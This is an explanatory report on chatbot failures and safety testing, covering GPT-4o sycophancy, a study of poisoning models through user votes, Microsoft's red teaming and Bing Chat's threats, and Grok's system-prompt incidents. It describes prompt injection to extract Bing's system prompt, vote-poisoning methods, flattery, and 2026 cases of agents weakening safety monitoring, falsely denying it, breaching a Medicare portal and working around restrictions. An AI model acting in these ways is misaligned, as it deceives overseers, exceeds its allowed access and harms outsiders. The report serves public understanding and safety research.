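By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because it had kept the old weights, which users' conversations had not altered.

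OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users tire of after a week, but it won't help much if some of them keep enjoying it.

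The usual advice about Tay, which deals with hostile users, would not have prevented this failure, because OpenAI's users were voting sincerely for answers they liked. A filter like the one Ju and colleagues built would have kept nearly all of their feedback, since the users agreed with one another.

### Poisoning a model with votes

Users can also vote dishonestly. In the same year, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant a false belief in a language model by writing prompts and voting on the replies. Companies had plausible reasons for regarding such votes as fairly harmless. One person's votes are a tiny share of the total, users can't write the model's replies, and researchers thought this kind of training mostly changed a model's style, not its knowledge.

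The researchers simulated the feedback and used it to train small, freely available models with about 7 billion weights. In the basic experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, who was trying to make the model accept a false description of an invented animal. The rest were ordinary ratings. Before the attack, the model chose the false description over the correct answer, that no such animal exists, in 5 percent of two-choice questions. Afterward it did so in 51 to 65 percent, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company checking only overall quality would not have noticed the attack.

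On a question with two answers, 51 percent is about what guessing would produce. The attack stopped the model from favoring the true answer but did not make it reliably choose the false one. The attack worked better with false financial news, where the figure rose from 34 percent to about 81 percent.

Most worryingly, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile votes, and their share of the total made little difference. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still picked the false news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction, while honest votes are about other subjects and don't counteract them. A retrieval-based chatbot with live learning has the same weakness.

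The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, which is how people use chatbots. With the usual number of hostile examples, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave the planted answer only 16 percent of the time, and a company is unlikely to let one user supply half its feedback. The exception was insecure code. After the attack with 200 examples, the model wrote code with the planted weakness in 60 percent of its open-ended answers. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour a habit it already has than to teach it something new.

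They also tried a second common training method and got only 11 percent on the two-choice questions. They call this comparable to the first method, which overstates the result. They did not test a commercial system, where the company may discard suspicious votes or limit how many it takes from one person. Such a limit would be easy to add and would stop the simplest version of the attack, although someone with many accounts could get around it. The study shows that the attack is possible, but how often anyone could use it against a large company's model is unknown. The researchers warned the major providers before it became a practical concern.

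### Continual learning in 2026

Most systems that use reinforcement learning still stop learning once they are deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix": the developer trains the system, freezes it, and retrains it when its performance has dropped. They argue that this is a mistake because the world keeps changing after launch, and that a system that can't be perfect but still receives a score for what it does should keep learning from that score.

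The argument is about reinforcement learning in general, and it is a good one when a machine's score measures what its owner wants. For example, a pump controller that scores well for saving energy has really saved energy. But a chatbot's score often comes from the people it is talking to, who may be malicious or swayed by flattery, so learning faster from that score can also make the chatbot pick up bad behavior sooner.

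Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the delay to a lack of trust as much as to missing tools. Before a team lets a model's weights change routinely, it needs to know how to keep out poisoned data, protect privacy, stop the model from forgetting what it knew, test each new version against the last, and return to an earlier version if something breaks. The article tentatively predicts that learning after deployment will take hold first where there is a lot of valuable work and clear feedback.

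Programming tools fit that description, and some already seem to work this way. According to Greylock's *RL in Real Life*, the coding companies Cursor and Cognition were early to tune their products' suggestions in real time, based on which ones all their users accepted. If that is right, these products learn live, though "real time" could mean minutes or a day, and Greylock is an investment firm with a reason to be enthusiastic.

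An accepted suggestion is a better signal than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to use the code. But programmers decide in a second or two, and people accept working code without noticing that it is insecure. In open-ended answers, the attack by Hillel and colleagues was also most effective at promoting insecure code. They didn't test these products, and faking thousands of acceptances may be harder than casting votes. Still, a coding company has more reason than most to check what its model is learning.

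Frequent updates make it harder to check a model before release. Shuster and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody should deploy a model trained on new conversations until researchers had studied how the training affected its safety. Meta had months to do this. OpenAI checked its GPT-4o update extensively but still released it to every user before understanding what was wrong with it. The people who tried that update by hand were the ones who had noticed that something was off, and there is no time to try each version by hand when a product changes several times a day.

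## Adversarial testing and the launch of Bing Chat

The staff who tested GPT-4o by hand in 2025 did a job that barely existed when Microsoft launched Tay. Companies had long paid security experts to attack their own computer systems, a practice called red teaming. Adversarial testing of chatbots has the same name, and Microsoft set up a team for it after Tay. Experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours trying to break Bing Chat, a chatbot inside Microsoft's search engine, before it launched in February 2023. Within days of the launch, it had threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist.

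### What Microsoft changed after Tay

In November 2018, Microsoft published guidelines for companies that build chatbots. Lili Cheng, whose lab had developed Tay, announced them in a post for Microsoft (2018). She traced the lessons to a chat program she had worked on in 1995 and to recent products "such as Cortana and Zo", but did not mention Tay. Under the guidelines, developers should make clear that users may be talking to a machine, think about how people might abuse the bot, and keep it to its job. Cheng wrote that a bot for taking pizza orders should stay away from race, gender, religion and politics.

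Microsoft's undated training page *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* warns that on an internet full of anonymous, malicious users, "any system that can be exploited will be exploited". It says developers should filter both users' messages and the bot's replies, and should never leave moderation entirely to software. Open-ended conversation "can be considered high-risk", it says, because it needs a lot of prepared content and substantial monitoring. Nearly all of this seems to describe what went wrong with Tay, although the page doesn't name it. By the same standard, Bing Chat was also high-risk, since people could talk to it about anything.

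Journalists linked Microsoft's AI guidelines and internal rules to Tay, a connection Microsoft left out. VentureBeat framed the 2018 guidelines in terms of how far the company had come since Tay. In 2020, IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* presented the internal rules as a safeguard against another Tay, though none of the remarks it quotes from Natasha Crampton, who had run Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI since July 2019, mention the chatbot. The article describes Aether, an ethics committee formed in 2017 that could only give advice, and Crampton's office, formed in 2018 with the power to set and enforce policy. Crampton was then trying out a Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for product teams. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) dates the first version of the standard to 2019 and a revision to 2022.

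The first version of the standard came more than three years after Tay. Tay may well have been one reason for it, but Microsoft was investing so heavily in AI that it would probably have written such rules anyway.

The red team's starting date is less certain. Microsoft gives 2018, and so does Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's founder, in a column for SC Media. But CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) says he launched it in 2019, when, by his account, very few people worked in the field. Yet a paper that Siva Kumar and seven Microsoft colleagues published in February 2020 names Facebook as the first company to start an AI red team and calls the field unexplored for others. Perhaps the Microsoft team was still too small to count, or did not yet use the name.

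According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI red team began with ordinary security holes and "evasion" attacks, which alter an input so that a program misclassifies it. Even in 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. A team with those priorities might not have found Tay's fault, because "repeat after me" didn't give anyone access to Microsoft's computers or fool a classifier. Testing for hateful or otherwise harmful replies became a large part of the work only later.

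Red-teaming was also slow. Tech Brew (2022) reported that red-team projects at Microsoft and Google usually took six weeks to three months. Neither company would say what share of its projects had undergone red-teaming.

### How the industry remembered Tay

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) shows what other organisations had learned from Tay. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations about attacks on their machine learning systems. They read out 11 attacks and asked which would hurt the organisation most. Data poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model theft with six.

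The researchers suggest that poisoning had caught businesses' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". That is a guess, but one interview supports it. A financial technology company that used machine learning to recommend products said it worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay".

If the guess is right, many of these organisations feared something that no outsider has shown happened to Tay. Tay did copy strangers' words on command, but that wasn't on the list of 11.

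The fear had led to little action. Only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" next to ordinary email fraud. Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the share of organisations without the right tools as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another, and the votes for the worst attack add up to 29, although each organisation had only one. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity firms, so the organisations surveyed probably worried about attacks more than most businesses did.

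Siva Kumar and colleagues also limited the study to failures caused by a malicious attacker. This limit was a sensible way to keep the study manageable, and it matched how most people remembered Tay, but it excluded software that fails while people use it in good faith.

### One model attacks another

Human testers are expensive and tend to think of the same attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with Peter Lee's admission of a "critical oversight" in preparing Tay. The paper proposes reducing such oversights by having one language model write attacks on another.

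Their target was a chatbot that the AI company DeepMind had built from its language model Gopher, which has 280 billion weights. The researchers also used Gopher to write the test questions. In the simplest version, they gave it the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. They put each question to the chatbot and had a classifier judge whether the reply was offensive. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7 percent.

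The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to ask questions that got worse replies. An attacker trained only for success might end up asking one question forever, so they also penalised it for moving away from the kind of question it had asked before. Roughly, with a weight *α* on the penalty, the attacker tried to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{offensiveness of the reply}\;-\;\alpha\times\text{distance from its earlier questions}$$

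When *α* was 0.3, more than 40 percent of the attacker's questions got an offensive reply. But 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it led to offensive replies, so the questions mostly exposed the same fault repeatedly. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those of paid human testers and about as effective at provoking offensive replies.

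People and the program found different problems. More than a third of the human testers' questions were offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of those from the simplest automated version, so the program covered more of the innocent questions that get an offensive answer. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in an offensive reply, 37 never occurred in the data from human testers. The researchers could sometimes trace a reply to its origin. The chatbot often told a joke about dyslexic people, which appeared 546 times in its training text.

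The main experiment would have excluded "repeat after me", the phrase that exposed Tay's fault, because the researchers discarded every test message without a question mark. They could have changed that rule in a minute, but only if they had thought of it. They say the method can't find every critical oversight and should complement testing by hand.

Anthropic continued to collect attacks from people and released 38,961 of them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The paper compared models of three sizes and found that larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained by reinforcement learning on people's preferences. Size made no clear difference for the other kinds of model tested. By the end of 2022, a company preparing a chatbot could therefore start from published testing methods and a large collection of attacks.

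### How Microsoft prepared Bing Chat

Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing, with a waiting list, on 7 February 2023. The chat feature ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Three days later the podcast Hard Fork released an interview with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Unlike Cheng's guidelines, Scott credited Tay. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him calling it "one of the catalyzing events" that made the company get serious about AI safety and ethics. Scott said that when OpenAI's new model arrived, there was less resistance inside Microsoft than one might imagine, because staff knew what they had to do so "that we could launch it with confidence". He added that Microsoft would probably still make mistakes with Bing.

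Scott was promoting a product in its first week, and his account of the past served that purpose. Still, he had no need to mention an embarrassment from seven years earlier, and his account is the most direct statement by a senior executive that Tay changed how Microsoft works. Mollman goes further and suggests that Tay helped put Microsoft ahead of Google. Scott's remarks support only the weaker claim that Microsoft's safety work made the launch easier to approve.

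His confidence had some basis. In August 2023, Microsoft wrote that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts had spent hundreds of hours probing Bing Chat before its release. Others had already tested GPT-4 on its own. These experts tested the whole search product, acting as both ordinary and malicious users. They repeated their attempts because a language model can answer the same message harmlessly once and badly the next time. Microsoft says it used the findings to measure the risks and build protections before the launch. This account is more detailed than any Lee had given of the tests of Tay.

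Microsoft had also tested the chatbot on members of the public. Its internal codename, Sydney, appeared in experiments in India as early as 2020, and in late 2022 the company tested a version with GPT-4 there. On 23 November, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the bot was misbehaving and pasted in a conversation. When the user threatened to report the bot to its creator, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." If the transcript is genuine, a user found Bing Chat's most notorious fault and reported it to Microsoft eleven weeks before the launch. It is unknown whether anyone working on the launch read the complaint.

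OpenAI, which had built the model, had doubts too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing, because it would take more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead. The warning, as reported, was about odd answers in general and did not predict threats or declarations of love.

### The first ten days

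On 8 February, a day after the preview opened, a student named Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt. He used prompt injection, writing a message that overrides the developer's instructions. In the system prompt, Microsoft told the model that it was the chat mode of Bing and must not disclose the name Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, another user, used the same method and posted the result on Twitter.

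This was ordinary hostile use and fairly harmless, but the incidents that followed were odder. A few days later, von Hagen asked Bing Chat what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet, called him a threat and told him that "my rules are more important than not harming you". When another user asked about the release of a new film, it insisted that the year was still 2022. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, it said that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife.

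On 15 February, Microsoft published a post on its Bing blog about Bing Chat's first week. The company said that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft explained that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. The company also admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the chat for entertainment.

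Two days later Microsoft imposed limits of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one answer. It said the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It also made Bing Chat end a conversation when a user asked about the chatbot's feelings. Many users complained that Bing Chat had become useless. Microsoft then raised the limits in steps, eventually to 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day.

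The explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation well but fits von Hagen's case badly, because he seems to have received the threat after asking a simple question. The trouble there came from the web search, which found a post about how he had tricked the chatbot. Bing Chat's weights were frozen, so users could not teach it anything in the way people feared with Tay. But its web search could retrieve what people had written about it that week, and a limit on turns does not prevent those results from influencing its answers, as they did here.

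Microsoft had far more control over Bing Chat than over Tay, as this comparison shows.

| | Tay (2016) | Bing Chat (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Live learning | Microsoft hinted at it; no outsider has documented a case | None through the weights, but web search brought in fresh posts |
| Filters | Prepared answers on a few subjects; no working check on dictated text | System prompt and protections based on test findings |
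| Hostile testing | "Stress-tested", with no details | Dozens of experts, hundreds of hours |
| Staged access | Open to anybody on Twitter from the first day | Trials in India, then a waiting list |
| Ability to restrict | Blocked some subjects during the day, then took the bot offline | Limited the length of conversations and kept the service running |
| Public explanation | An apology that did not name the fault | A partial explanation within about a week |

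Bing Chat also caused a different kind of harm from Tay. Tay posted its replies directly to Twitter, while Bing Chat answered one person at a time, and strangers saw its replies only if that person published them. But a threat in a private conversation is directed at the user, and a lonely or unstable user might take it more seriously than a journalist did.

### Why tests for misuse miss long conversations

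A tester looking for misuse usually tries to get a specific kind of output, such as a racist joke or instructions for a weapon. After each attempt, the tester records the result and starts a new conversation, because earlier messages would affect the next result. This is an efficient way to try many attacks, but it also keeps nearly all conversations short.

Long conversations are different because a language model reads its own earlier replies along with the user's messages. If one reply is hostile, the text it is continuing now contains a hostile speaker, and another hostile line becomes more likely. Microsoft could have known this, because a year before Bing Chat's launch, Perez and colleagues had let their attacking model hold conversations with the DeepMind chatbot of up to eight messages from each side. When the attacker was trying to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies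 tended to rise as the conversation went on, and a reply was more likely to be offensive if more of the earlier ones had been. They concluded that it was important to stop such conversations as early as possible, which is roughly what Microsoft did in February 2023.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this can defeat a test. Suppose that after a normal reply, the chance that the next one is hostile is *h*, and after a hostile reply it is *s*. If *x*ₜ is the share of conversations in which reply number *t* is hostile, and every conversation starts normally, then

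$$x_t = s\,x_{t-1} + h\,(1-x_{t-1}),\qquad x_0=0$$

Two hypothetical chatbots both have an *h* of 0.2 percent. One has an *s* of 90 percent and returns to normal fairly easily, while the other has an *s* of 99 percent and hardly ever does.

| Reply number | Calms down easily | Hardly ever calms down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 11.7% |

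A tester who starts a new conversation after each reply measures only *h* and finds no difference between the two chatbots. They are still hard to tell apart after five replies, but after a hundred, the stubborn one is hostile about six times as often. The table also shows why a five-turn limit was such an effective emergency measure: it ends conversations before the difference matters, even if nobody knows why the model gets stuck.

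In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the rise over time appeared when the attacker was being provocative, so it doesn't prove that a friendly user would have the same problem. Roose was also probing the chatbot when he asked about its hidden, darker wishes. But there is no clear line between an attack and ordinary curiosity, and many people who would never try to get a slur out of a chatbot will ask whether it has feelings.

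The testers probably had enough time to find the problem. If "hundreds of hours" means about 500 in total, they could have held 250 conversations as long as Roose's. If one in a hundred such conversations went badly wrong, they would have had a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. So either they held few conversations of that length, or they saw strange replies and did not think them important enough to delay the launch. Microsoft has not said which. It has admitted that it hadn't foreseen people chatting for entertainment, which suggests that the testers playing ordinary users mostly imagined someone looking up an answer.

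Testers must also recognise a failure when they see one. Perez and colleagues point out that a classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation. It also won't detect a chatbot declaring its love for a user or arguing with one about the date. Such replies contain no forbidden words and don't help a criminal, so a tester working through categories of harm might have marked them as harmless. The people who tested GPT-4o by hand had the same difficulty two years later.

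### Testing since Bing Chat

Hostile testing grew quickly after 2023. In the summer of 2023, more than 2,500 hackers attacked AI systems at the security conference DEF CON, according to Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023). Testers also had to change their techniques. Siva Kumar told CSO that the tool his team had used on earlier machine learning systems "broke" when GPT-4 arrived.

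By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues had carried out more than 80 red-teaming operations on over 100 Microsoft products. Many of their lessons would have been useful in 2016. The team starts from the harm a product could do and works backwards to the ways of causing it. For Tay, that would have meant starting with an offensive tweet under Microsoft's name. They also find that simple tricks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Writing a forbidden request on an image was enough to trick one model that could read pictures. Tricks that people write by hand also spread much more widely on internet forums than those that researchers generate with algorithms, as "repeat after me" did on 4chan.

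Their most important lesson for Bing Chat is that a chatbot can fail users who mean no harm. They argue that a harmful reply is probably worse when it goes to an innocent user than when an attacker gets the same reply. Yet most safety research assumes bad intentions and overlooks accidental failures. In one of their projects, testers held multi-turn conversations while playing people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or was thinking of self-harm. They suggest that testers ask whether a reply makes them uncomfortable, a judgment that a list of forbidden topics cannot replace.

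Microsoft hasn't always kept to this view in public. In February 2024, users published prompts that had made its chatbot, by then called Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. The company said the prompts were deliberate attempts to get around its safety filters and that people using the service as intended would not see such replies. That may have been true of those prompts, but not everyone who got such replies from Bing Chat a year earlier had been trying to get around its filters.

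Some researchers think the industry expects too much of red teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent exercises and found little agreement about what the term covers or how to judge the results. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but don't protect much. Bing Chat supports their argument, because "dozens of experts" and "hundreds of hours" describe the effort spent on testing but not which conversations the testers tried.

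The latest figures from Microsoft, published in September 2026, have the same weakness. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but that is roughly one red-team operation for every 25 reviews, so most products evidently reach the public without one. The team deliberately concentrates on new and high-impact technology, and product groups check the rest themselves. These figures give a rough answer to the question that Microsoft declined to answer in 2022.

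Microsoft's researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common measures of red teaming and in using one model to evaluate another's replies, and concluded that both can give unreliable results about safety. For example, the percentage of attacks that succeed depends on which attacks the testers chose. Microsoft has also written a policy for open-ended conversation with chatbots that remember their users. It requires measures against humanlike behaviour and emotional entanglement, and would have applied to nearly everything that made Bing Chat famous.

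Companies now also repeat their tests. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a tool that turns each fault the red team finds into a test that developers can rerun whenever the system changes. OpenAI also uses one model's attacks to train another. CX Today's *OpenAI and Microsoft Double Down Cyber Defense as Autonomous Threats Accelerate* reports that OpenAI built an attacker called GPT-Red and trained GPT-5.6 on the prompt injections it wrote. OpenAI said this made the new model highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. That is encouraging, though it is easier to make a model resist an attacker it has trained against than one it hasn't.

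In October 2026, a month after Microsoft's report, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. These failures did not depend on a hostile user. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI had published by the middle of the month, most of them from May or June. In one, according to Information Age, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it only in September. On 20 October, ABC News reported two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence with a task but that it had no satisfying explanation.

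Anthropic's cases complicate the argument for testing because some of them happened during tests. The company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

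A model that can fill in forms on other people's websites can harm outsiders even during testing. The usual case for testing before release assumes that a failure in the laboratory harms nobody, which was true when the worst result was an offensive sentence on a tester's screen. Anthropic described the effects as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the work customers will give the model.

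## Grok's extremist posts on X

A chatbot that answers in public can harm people outside the conversation using only its own account. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in public on X, which was called Twitter when Tay posted there. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and around the turn of 2026 it made sexualised pictures, at strangers' request, of real people, some of them apparently children.

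### What public posting adds to the risk

xAI connected Grok to X on 7 March 2025. A user can tag the bot's account under somebody else's post and ask a question, and the answer appears in the same thread. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes people using it as a referee in arguments. *Asking Grok* (2026) reports a sample of 452,045 of its posts from the first 83 days, or almost four a minute. That is a minimum, since the researchers collected only some of the posts. After discarding incomplete threads, they had 169,137 requests with their replies, and 69,157 different posts that people had asked the bot to look at.

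Those 69,157 posts make X riskier than a private chat. In a private chat, a language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's messages and perhaps some search results. On X, Grok also reads posts by other people, who may never have spoken to it. Anyone can summon Grok under someone else's hateful post, and that post can then influence its reply even though the model's weights are frozen.

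Grok's replies on X appear immediately under the company's name. Someone who coaxes an offensive sentence out of it there can link to the post, whereas a private chatbot would leave them with only a screenshot, which other people may doubt. Staff can delete the post, but by then people have seen it, and the bot may later find reports of it in a web search.

### The changed instructions of February and May 2025

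Grok's first two scandals on X came from edits to its system prompt. In February 2025, users reading the prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed this. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

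The second edit had a more visible effect. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the bot on X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white people there are being systematically exterminated. Grok wrote that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as "real and racially motivated", according to The Intercept (2025). Language models can make up accounts of their own instructions, so this is poor evidence, but xAI later confirmed that somebody had altered the prompt.

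Users noticed the replies before xAI said anything about them. Platformer reports that some of the replies disappeared and that xAI did not answer reporters for more than a day. On 16 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". According to Neowin, the company said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process, but did not say who it was. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible.

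xAI made three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

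The May edit changed Grok's answers for everyone on X in one step, whereas live learning would have let trolls change Tay's gradually. One person had changed a few lines of text, and xAI could undo the edit just as quickly because the model itself had not changed.

### Sixteen hours in July

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the line instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler, the name of a robot version of him in an old video game.

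Some of the worst exchanges began with posts that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in Texas floods. A user asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure could best deal with such posts. PC Gamer reproduces Grok's answer, which called the posts "vile anti-white hate" and continued, "Adolf Hitler, no question." In another reply, Grok wrote that if calling out such people made it "literally Hitler", then "pass the mustache".

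That Tuesday, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). X took several hours to delete some of the posts, The Journal reports. On Wednesday, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He later blamed a fault in the system prompt that had let people manipulate Grok.

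xAI's full explanation came on 12 July, with an apology for the bot's "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model brought back a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday. News reports agree on the 16 hours, but they all got the figure from xAI.

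xAI also said that it had noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and begun investigating immediately. If so, at least three hours passed between noticing the fault and switching the bot off. xAI never said whether the round-the-clock team it had promised in May was on duty that night.

xAI withdrew several things. It removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday, took the old instructions out of the software, rebuilt the system around the model and promised to publish the new prompt. Then it turned the bot back on. It did not withdraw the model, which it said had nothing to do with the cause.

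### How the instructions worked

Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed for the posts. The first was to tell it like it is, without fear of offending politically correct people. The second was to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect that in the response. The third was to reply to the post "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the post's content.

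None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and each might look reasonable on its own. But when a user tags Grok under a hateful post, the model reads that post as part of the thread. The first line then removes a reason to hold back, the second makes hatred the tone to match, and the third favours a lively answer over a refusal. xAI said the lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases and to reinforce hate speech from the same thread. As in Bing Chat's long conversations, each such reply also makes another more likely.

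The number of hateful replies depends partly on users and partly on the company. If the bot sends *N* replies, a share *s* of them in hostile threads, and in such threads it echoes the hostility with probability *e*, while a check before posting catches a share *c* of the results, then

$$\text{hateful replies published}=N\,s\,e\,(1-c)$$

In a hypothetical example, a bot posts 100,000 replies, and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are in hostile threads. If the bot echoes the hostility once in 500 times and nothing checks its replies, it publishes two hateful ones. If new instructions raise that rate to one in five, it publishes 200, even though users are no more hostile than before. A check that catches 95 percent of these would reduce the number to 10. Trolls can raise the share of replies in hostile threads (*s*) by summoning the bot under more hateful posts, but the company controls how often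 the bot echoes hostility (*e*) and how well its replies are checked (*c*).

xAI said it had identified the lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing whether the bad behaviour stops. This is a good method, but xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders have to take its word for them.

Some experts doubted that a prompt alone could explain the posts. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* cites one who thought a change in the model's training was a more likely explanation. He said that relying on one system prompt to restrain Grok would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet.

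The two explanations are compatible. Instructions can only bring out what a model is able to write, and a model with stronger training against hate speech might have been no worse than rude when given the same three lines. xAI may be right that the update triggered the posts, but it goes too far in calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model", unless it tried the same instructions on other models and got the same result.

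### What the published prompt showed

Reporters could read Grok's prompt on GitHub, so they had a theory about the posts days before xAI explained them. On 10 July, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) linked the posts to the prompt's "politically incorrect" line, and NPR had made the same connection by then. This was a benefit of the promise made in May, since nobody outside Microsoft could look up Tay's rules in 2016.

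However, the line they found isn't among the three that xAI blamed. Those three came in through old code, so someone reading the published file may have been unable to tell that the bot was following them. If so, the published prompt showed the instructions xAI intended the bot to receive, which for 16 hours differed from those it actually received.

The reporters may also have been right, and xAI's account incomplete. The published line was added over the weekend and the old instructions only late on Monday night, so the dates of the first extremist posts would be good evidence. Any posts from Sunday would be hard to blame on Monday's update. xAI removed the published line on Tuesday, so it evidently suspected that line at first, or at least thought it unsafe.

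In *No Grok No*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this the third and worst incident in an escalating series and wrote that three times "is enemy action". The evidence doesn't establish intent, but it does show that xAI failed three times in five months to control what went into its bot's instructions, even though it had promised better reviews after the second failure.

Maginative reports that Turkey blocked access to some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan, and that the European Commission received a complaint about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians.

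### Is Grok another Tay?

Journalists compared Grok with Tay within days, sometimes for the wrong reason. Jacobin's *Grok’s Antisemitic Meltdown Was Entirely Predictable* (2025) likens the two because Tay learned from what users fed it and Grok "can learn from all the data on X". Nobody outside Microsoft has shown that Tay's abusive posts came from what it learned from users. According to xAI, Grok's model did not change in July, so it learned nothing then.

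There is a good case that Grok's likeness to Tay is superficial, and that malicious users caused Tay's failure while Grok produced an extreme version of what xAI had asked for. Much of Tay's abuse consisted of sentences that users had dictated with "repeat after me". The user who asked Grok about historical figures had asked a leading question, but Grok itself named Hitler and expressed approval of him. Microsoft had also tried to make Tay inoffensive, at least on a few subjects, whereas Musk advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least beholden to liberal opinion, and xAI asked it in writing to be politically incorrect.

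Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, made a similar distinction in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025). He was less interested in whether people could trick a bot into saying terrible things than in whether the rants came from users' prodding or from instructions that had been flawed all along.

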